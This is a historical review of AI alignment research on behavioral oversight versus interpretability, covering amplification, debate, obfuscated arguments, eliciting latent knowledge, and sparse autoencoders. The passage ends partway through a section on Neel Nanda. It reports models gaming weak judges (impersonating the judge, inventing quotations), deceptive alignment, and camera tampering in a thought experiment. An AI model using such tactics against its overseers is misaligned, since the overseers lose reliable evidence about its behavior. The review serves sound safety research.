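# How opinion shifted on behavioral oversight versus interpretability, 2016 to 2025

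## The early case for judging outputs with AI help, 2016 to 2018

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Part of the field studies supervision, particularly how people can train and check a system more capable than they are. Behavioral oversight means supervising an AI by judging its outputs and actions, without examining the computation behind them. Interpretability is the study of that internal computation. For example, if an AI writes a program, running the program on test cases and rewarding the AI when the program passes is behavioral oversight. Examining the AI's neural network while it writes, to look for a part that becomes active only during tests, is interpretability. Between 2016 and 2025, many researchers changed their view of how well behavioral oversight can work without interpretability.

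The discussion began with a weakness in human judgment. Developers often train AI systems by having people score or compare outputs, then training the system to produce more of what they rated highly. This fails when the raters cannot tell good work from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a public transit system. A rater's judgment of a proposed design may be far from correct, and learning from real outcomes instead means waiting about ten years for each one. The usual alternative is to train on something easier to measure, such as the satisfaction that users report. But a system that maximizes reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

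The problem remains even with far stronger models. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists arguments that humans cannot evaluate among the obstacles to handing alignment research to AI agents. One of its two leading candidate remedies is scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. Amplification and debate were early proposals of this kind.

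### Amplification

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 paper, had described the basic idea in October 2016. A person working with a weak question-answering system can answer a question that the system cannot answer alone. In his example, the system cannot determine whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The person instead asks how much of each dissolves in a liter, gets answers of 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

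Amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), makes a training loop out of this:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current assistant answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train a new assistant to produce that combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the new assistant.

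Amplify(H, X) denotes a person, H, working with several copies of an assistant, X. X is trained to predict what Amplify(H, X) would answer. At first X answers at random, so H has to answer without useful help, and X learns only the simplest answers. With X's help, H can then answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. If H splits each question into three subquestions, ten levels of splitting produce 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, small questions, far more than a person could work through. The hope is that X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H.

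In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano compared the loop to DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero picks each move with 1,600 steps of search and trains a network to pick the same moves without searching. The improved network then makes the search stronger. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and there is no such rule for judging transit systems. OpenAI explained in its summary that the Go method reinforces an existing training signal, whereas amplification has to build one. The only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and weighs the replies, including any value judgments.

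Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 example calls to the splitting procedure per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. The experiments showed that the loop can be stable. But the researchers acknowledged that they did not test whether people can split up real problems, because a hand-coded algorithm took the person's place.

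Christiano wanted to make AI safe without making it much less capable. Developers discard the tree of subquestions after training, so the finished assistant is a single model that answers directly and should run about as fast as a rival trained without such care. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, he called competitiveness "a key desideratum". He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit much more pessimistic about the problem, was more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing.

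### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a related method in *AI safety via debate*, which they arrived at while trying to understand amplification better. Two AIs receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the AIs by having them play this zero-sum game against each other. After training, the opening answer can be used without running the debate.

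"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters answering a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison of destinations would involve a great many considerations, but the debate follows only the line of argument where each side thinks the other is weakest. For this to favor the truth, according to the paper, it must be "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as an empirical claim to test in each setting.

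Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A polynomial-time judge does work that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes questions about perfect play in board games of limited length.

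A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle only questions in the class P. If one AI can supply evidence for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions in the larger class NP. In a debate, an opponent can reply to the first AI, Alice. She wins on question q if she can make a statement x that leads the judge to side with her whatever the reply y, or in symbols, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"). Every PSPACE problem can be written in this alternating form, with a number of turns polynomial in the length of the question, so a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE question by watching a debate if both sides play optimally. Irving, Christiano and Amodei offered this as an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

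Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 82,026 primes below 2²⁰ (1,048,576), when there are actually 82,025. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false. If she gives the correct 43,390 for the lower half, she must give 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many, and Bob points to that half. Alice must then split it in two, and Bob again picks the part with the false count. Ten halvings leave 1,024 numbers in dispute, and 20 leave one, which the judge tests for primality. In total, the judge does 20 small additions and one primality test, and doubling the range would add only one more round.

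All this assumes that Bob knows which half contains the lie. If he picks a half that Alice has counted correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If Bob had to guess at every step, he would reach the error in about one in a million debates. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Later work on obfuscated arguments questioned that assumption. Such arguments are long and contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

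The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize a digit from a few random non-blank pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The player whose digit the judge scored higher won. With debate, accuracy rose to 88.9% for six pixels and 85.2% for four. The gain does not come simply from cutting ten options to two, because the liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image and needed only one to succeed. When the liar did not have to commit to a false digit in advance, accuracy fell to 74.4% for six pixels and 59.7% for four.

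These figures are weak evidence about human judges. The judge was a network with no prior opinions for a debater to flatter, and the players could pick misleading pixels but could not fake one, whereas a sentence can be false. The players' advantage was that they saw more than the judge, and extra information is easier to convey than better reasoning. The experiment also did not test whether AIs can learn to debate well, because the players were search programs with full access to the judge. Irving and colleagues also had people play a version in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but these games were informal. They also worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion.

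### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote the most detailed early criticism of amplification, *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). It includes Christiano's replies alongside Yudkowsky's objections, so readers can see where they differed.

Yudkowsky doubted that a group of well-meaning assistants would itself be well-meaning. He pictured a vast bureaucracy whose members each work for one day and never see the whole. He asked whether assistants who know algebra but no calculus could jointly invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. If they could, no member would understand the method, so none could tell whether the group was using it for good or ill. Christiano replied that misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. He wanted to build weak agents free of harmful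 optimization, combine them without introducing any, and repeat, and he said this did not rely on well-meaning members making a well-meaning group. He granted that aligned agents can jointly carry out harmful optimization, and he suggested experiments to find out how far people can divide up intellectual work. Christiano had stated a condition for success but had not shown that anyone could meet it. The toy experiments published later that year did not test this, because the way they split up tasks was coded by hand.

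Another objection was that testers can easily confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but would find it much harder to confirm that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. He thought an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid it, which was what excited him about Christiano's work. But an imitation only good enough to fool an inspector would offer no protection against anything the inspector could not detect. Christiano agreed about perfect imitation but thought it implausible and was not counting on it. He instead proposed informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer gets insight into the weaker agent's thinking, for example through shared network weights, and can then recognize an action with a harmful hidden purpose.

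Exact imitation also looked far too demanding. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but still cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that imitated people exactly would have to be more capable than they are, so developers would need a dangerous superintelligence before they could start building a safe one. Christiano accepted this too, but said cruder imitations would be enough if they did no harmful optimization. They would make many mistakes, and further rounds of amplification would have to make up for the lost competence.

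Yudkowsky's last major complaint was that the plan would be too slow. In an earlier version, as he understood it, developers would train a million predictors, hoping that at least one was honest, and compare their outputs. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal and thought that even a tenfold slowdown almost certainly would be. But he said the million predictors had been only one of several options, and that he had since become pessimistic about it and "more optimistic about verification and transparency".

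Yudkowsky thought the scheme would work only for someone who already had an aligned superintelligence, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

### Christiano's plans for looking inside

In this exchange, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would be largely convinced his own approach was doomed if either informed oversight or reliability turned out to be impossible. His replies therefore don't fit a simple split between one camp that trusted outputs and another that wanted to examine internals. By reliability he meant that a system never fails catastrophically, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs, and in early 2018 he had three techniques in mind for achieving it.

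In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make a model behave disastrously, and developers train the model on what it finds, but the search can always miss something. Verification would prove that no such input exists, but only if someone could specify what to prove. Transparency, which in Christiano's usage overlapped with interpretability, meant examining a model's internal computation during training. He explained its value with a thought experiment about aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Behavioral tests might suggest that the humans always work faithfully. Looking inside their heads might reveal that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would stop at the first chance of escape.

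He expected these techniques and amplification to depend on each other. Understanding the thoughts of a model smarter than its developers would probably require an even smarter overseer, which amplification was supposed to provide. He also worried that repeatedly training a model on the flaws that transparency reveals might remove only the flaws people can understand. For debate, Irving and colleagues suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activity. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, but not necessarily easy to refute before a judge. Even if debate worked, they expected to need other methods alongside it.

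By the time of the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano was optimistic about verification, interpretability and adversarial training, while MIRI was pessimistic about all three. He described a case that adversarial training cannot handle. A model might behave badly only when its input meets a condition that is easy to recognize but very hard to satisfy on purpose, so no adversary could produce an input that triggers the failure. Interpretability might still reveal that the model was checking for the condition. Christiano thought this could plausibly work, but said of this side of the problem, "I haven't thought that much about it".

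## Why AI-assisted judgment came to look insufficient, 2020 to 2021

In 2020 and 2021, researchers who had worked on amplification and debate, including Christiano, described how both methods could fail. A model might behave well only because someone is judging it. A debater might make an argument whose error nobody can find. A model might also have information that people cannot work out even with AI help.

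### Models that behave well only under judgment

A model might have a goal its developers did not intend and give the answers they reward only to keep them from changing it, like the humans in Christiano's thought experiment about aliens. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Better judges do not solve the problem, since the model's answers during training really are good.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, compared the leading plans by asking two questions about each. The first, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that pursued the training objective. The second, inner alignment, is whether training produces a model that pursues it. Amplification and debate offer a better objective, so they mainly address outer alignment. Hubinger thought earlier writing had neglected inner alignment,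 and nine of the 11 proposals combine a training method with some check on the resulting model.

In Hubinger's versions of amplification, the person and assistants who produce the training answers also examine the new model with transparency tools and search for inputs that make it misbehave. They can do this periodically, or developers can train the model directly to lower the risk of catastrophe that the examiners report. In his version of debate, each debater can inspect the other's internal computation and win by showing the judge evidence of deception. Irving and colleagues had suggested such access in 2018 as an addition to debate, and Hubinger's case for the inner alignment of debate rested on it. He warned that these versions were his own and that the inventors of the methods might not endorse them.

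He also thought a check made after training would probably miss a deceptive model, because it is hard to build tools that hold up against a model trying to trick them. The examiners would have to catch deception as soon as it appeared, or verify some simpler property that rules it out. His example was myopia, where a model chooses its output by a fixed standard rather than by the output's consequences. Debate had a further problem, because debaters need examples of deception to learn to expose it, and making those examples means training deceptive models.

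Hubinger argued that good training answers were not enough to make amplification or debate safe. This is no reason to doubt that either method could produce such answers.

### Obfuscated arguments

The next problem affects the quality of the judgments. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They accepted judges who got full marks on a short critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics problem, so that the debated problems would be hard for the judges.

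At first, dishonest debaters won with familiar tricks, such as making ambiguous statements and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano countered this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could take the copy's place. Barnes and Christiano found similar fixes for evasion and misleading implications, but not for obfuscated arguments.

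To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends both points in the same way. In a version from formal logic, she defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether A is true. She can split each assertion again using a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and exactly one is false.

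Barnes and Christiano also gave an example with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A fast test shows that it has prime factors, but no known fast method finds them on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater who denies that it has any can pick a number X and claim that it has no prime factor below X and none above X. Her honest opponent knows that at least one claim is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. In the earlier prime-counting example, by contrast, Bob could recount each half and find the lie.

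The two researchers did not expect this trick to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They worried more about the physics arguments because, as far as they could tell, a debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, and the judge checks ten steps at random. The judge has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge sees ten correct steps, just as they would in an honest argument. The judge cannot reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be just as long and can also fail at a single step. A dishonest critic can then say that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and the honest debater cannot prove otherwise without going through every step.

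The 2018 theorem does not help here, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA. For these problems, one party can write out a complete proof of polynomial length, and a judge can check it in polynomial time using random choices. This limit removes much of debate's original appeal, which was that the judge could trust a huge argument after seeing a small part of it.

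Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope "overly optimistic". They still thought debate might let people verify arguments too large to check unaided, as long as those arguments were small compared with the computation used in training. But they believed many important decisions could not be justified this way. Amplification has the same weakness, since a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. The resulting wrong answer may look right until someone examines the whole tree of subquestions.

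Irving and others had warned years earlier that good play in a debate might be too hard to compute. The new finding was that people could deliberately create such situations in ordinary language. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed a "solution to obfuscated arguments" among the things debate would need.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error:

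1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate repeats with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one directly.

In each round, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers. Suppose she hides one false subclaim among ten and neither of them knows which one it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, so she gains very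 little from obfuscation.

In the main theorem, d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. An honest Alice can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however powerful Bob is. If Bob has somewhat more computing power than Alice, he can limit her average payoff to p/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small margin, whatever strategy she uses, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by answering correctly. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

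The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can answer every subquestion her argument raises and that the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority requires reversing a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of ten steps to be right, ρ is 10, because one error placed at random gives each step only a 10% chance of being wrong but always ruins the conclusion. Alice may lose if she has no stable argument for a true answer. The original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the researchers corrected in a July 2026 revision.

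When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the result of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) on the AI Alignment Forum, Barnes praised the mathematics, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, or that it solved the examples from 2020. Jacob Pfau asked why, since he expected most people who knew about the problem to learn something important from the result. Barnes replied that a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that she had always seen the difficulty as accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Irving agreed with her initial assessment and hoped for more experiments with people.

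Barnes's point seems right. The new rules make lying a losing strategy, but they recover only stable honest arguments, and nobody knows how common those are. Irving also explained that the result requires Bob to know what Alice knows. He thought this would hold if the two were similar models and Bob could see Alice's thoughts or context, but not if Alice were much stronger.

### Debates between language models

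Experiments with language models have mostly tested a simpler question, whether a critic helps a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the baseline, the model was rewarded when the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution and was rewarded when the judge rejected it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

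Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy then stayed near its peak, because developers without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

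The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words. When they weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. They concluded that a model trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

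Other results from 2026 also suggest that the gains depend on the judge and the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges saw no comparable gain in most settings.

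These experiments provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. In the main DeepMind experiment the critic spoke only once, and Elasky and colleagues found that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The studies show that a good critic can help a judge, but they leave open whether a judge can trust an argument too long for anyone to check.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In the forum exchange, Barnes noted that even a protocol that could recognize obfuscation might not be enough, because models may know things for which there is no argument that humans can understand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) addressed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They used the name ELK for the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

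"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI operates the machinery, and its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the AI looks for actions whose videos they will rate highly. Some of these actions might put a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The diamond would look safe in the video, even though the predictor must have represented what happened to it or the camera somewhere to forecast that video.

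Developers could add a "reporter", trained to use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

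In every training case the person's belief is true, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. They differ only when tampering is too subtle for people to notice. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes.

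Helping people judge harder cases would only partly solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that debate and amplification work perfectly, giving people honest AI assistants that can do science for them. A person with such help could stage subtler tampering and label it correctly, which would expose a reporter that simulates an unaided person. A reporter that simulates the assisted person would still pass, but would then fail if the SmartVault used something that even the assisted person did not understand.

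According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, this could happen because "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, gradually adjusts a network to reduce its errors, whether or not anyone understands the changes. Science adds knowledge in steps that people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, might be much cheaper to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. AI-assisted science might catch up with enough computation, but the report's goal was a method that costs only slightly more than training the unsafe system, in keeping with Christiano's long-standing concern for competitiveness.

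This worst-case argument shows only that the proposed training would not rule out human simulators, not that real models are likely to become them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that others hoped honest answers on easy questions might carry over to hard ones, or that people might use debate to train weaker AIs that then help solve alignment. In 2018 Christiano had expected amplification to provide an overseer able to understand a smarter model, but by 2021 he thought the most severe difficulties were those that remain even when amplification and debate succeed.

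The report concludes that leveraging "information beyond the behavior seems necessary". It looks for penalties, applied during training, that would favor the direct translator. One is a penalty on computation, since the human simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole chain of inference, while the direct translator might look up what the predictor has already computed. But if the predictor is large enough, translating its calculations could take longer than simulating a person. The report also gives a possible counterexample to each of the other penalties, although it calls some of the ideas promising.

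ELK is therefore the problem of finding a training method that draws on a model's internal knowledge. A solution need not involve reverse-engineering the network, though the report mentions mechanistic interpretability as one thing that might make ELK easy in practice.

Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. His co-authors held different views. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered up to $50,000 for a strategy that could handle all the known counterexamples. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. With honorable mentions, the awards came to $274,000. Some entries contained ideas new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

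*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, November 2022) restated the problem. A model may usually predict a video of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe. If it makes the same prediction because someone has tampered with the camera, a detector should flag that the prediction has an unusual cause. This led the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to look for a mathematical definition of an explanation of a network's behavior. By 2024, ARC described most of the approaches in the ELK report as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing" in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*.

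## The rise and partial retreat of interpretability, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan that used behavioral oversight and interpretability for different purposes. Its new superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work.

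In Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said the Superalignment team would first build an AI roughly as good as a person at alignment research, then have it work out how to align its successors. The team therefore had to distinguish an AI that was honestly helping from one that was pretending to help. Leike expected scalable oversight to supply the training signal, because judging research is easier than producing it. Developers would then check the trained model with other methods, including automated interpretability and deliberate searches for bad behavior. They would not train the model to pass these checks, so passing them would be independent evidence that it was aligned.

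Leike also described a way to test oversight. Researchers plant flaws in good answers and train a copy of the model to tell the flawed versions from the originals. They then ask the original model to critique the flawed versions and count how often it mentions the planted flaw. If the trained copy spotted 90% of the flaws and the critiques mentioned only 50%, the model would be failing to report many flaws it could detect. This tests for something close to the ELK problem without requiring anyone to understand the network, but it works only for flaws that a person or a model can plant.

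He called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He saw a good chance of solving alignment from behavior alone, and he could not give a good account of how understanding a model's internals would align a superintelligence. But he thought it would be crazy not to try, because researchers can measure every neuron in a network exactly and change any value. In his view, interpretability had not yet produced a clear success with language models. He would have been impressed if someone had discovered something new about a large reward model, the model that scores answers during training.

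The team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, tested whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor without copying its mistakes. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older. On language tasks, this typically closed about half the gap between the weak model's score and the score GPT-4 reached when trained on correct answers. For example, if those scores were 60% and 90%, closing half the gap would mean scoring 75%. An extra training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidently disagreeing with its supervisor raised the share of the gap closed to nearly 80%. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers also warned that human errors might be easier for future models to imitate than the weak model's errors were for GPT-4, which is the human simulator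 problem from the ELK report.

Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, less than a year into the plan. The company disbanded the team before anyone could find out whether the plan's division of labor would work. Leike said that safety had taken second place to products, and he joined Anthropic.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers at first hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time. In 2023 an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalled in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that it found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

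The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one concept is present at a time, its direction identifies it, but at least one neuron has to help represent more than one concept.

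A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this mixing. At each word, the activity in one layer of the language model is a list of numbers, x. The SAE converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then uses f to rebuild the original activity as x̂:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. Newer designs keep features sparse in other ways. After training, people or another AI read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it.

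Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raised hopes because researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. In principle, an SAE could reveal a concept related to deception that no researcher had thought to test for. Dario Amodei recounted in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including subtle ones such as musical genres that express discontent. Researchers could also strengthen a feature. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

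Anthropic then began tracing how features affect one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas. That feature and the one for "capital" together activate a feature for Austin. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features found were at most about 3% of the total.

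### Amodei's case for a brain scan

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that interpretability work had become urgent. Developers can look for deception by talking to a model, but a deceptive model will try to give reassuring answers. He compared this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might reveal something, but nobody should rely on it. He also thought interpretability could help settle whether the danger was real, since nobody had yet caught a model thinking deceitful or power-hungry thoughts outside somewhat artificial experiments.

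He wanted a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that users could exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment. Leike, by contrast, planned to keep checks separate from training. Repeated scanning and retraining could lead developers to remove only the flaws they can understand, a risk Christiano had raised in 2018.

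Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei strongly expected it to become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates interpretability might not be ready in time. His proposals included more research funding and limits on chip exports to China, which he hoped would give democracies time to finish developing interpretability.

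His argument shows why behavioral tests are weak evidence about a deceptive model, but not that interpretability will be reliable. For that, he relied on the pace of recent progress. He acknowledged a remaining gap between finding concepts in a model and reducing risks. His main practical evidence was an exercise in which teams looked for a problem that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model, and some of the successful teams used interpretability tools.

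### Google DeepMind's negative results

A month before Amodei's essay, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with SAEs. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity and how few features they used. Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with. The DeepMind team reasoned that if SAEs would help with ambitious goals later, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not.

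The team compared SAE features with a linear probe for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the model's activity by a learned weight and adds up the results. Both methods used 4,046 training examples. The team then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks, or prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

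The team had expected SAEs to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that uses all of the model's activity can pick up accidental patterns in the training data, while a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to. But the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not even separate the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity than on the original, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

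SAEs helped the team find accidental differences between the datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Correcting these may have helped the linear probes too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Gemma may also have no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find. The experiment also partly tested the idea that classifiers built from a few understandable concepts cope better with new data, which could be false even if SAEs find real concepts.

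Other tests found weaknesses in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match the apparent benefits of SAEs in finding spurious patterns and poor-quality data. The 2026 study *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although the three designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of a network's activity without finding the concepts behind it.

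Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, though they still considered SAEs useful for exploring puzzling behavior. Linear probes also use a model's internal activity, so this was not a return to judging outputs alone. The results showed that people can detect some properties without first understanding the model. But a probe needs labeled examples, which people can easily provide for harmful and harmless requests but not for the cases ELK is about, where they cannot tell which answers are true.

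### Nanda's change of mind

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and co-wrote the report, made a broader argument in May 2025, writing in a personal capacity. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one, but he now rejected both views. He first presented his argument as a reply to Amodei, but corrected this after rereading the essay, because Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path.

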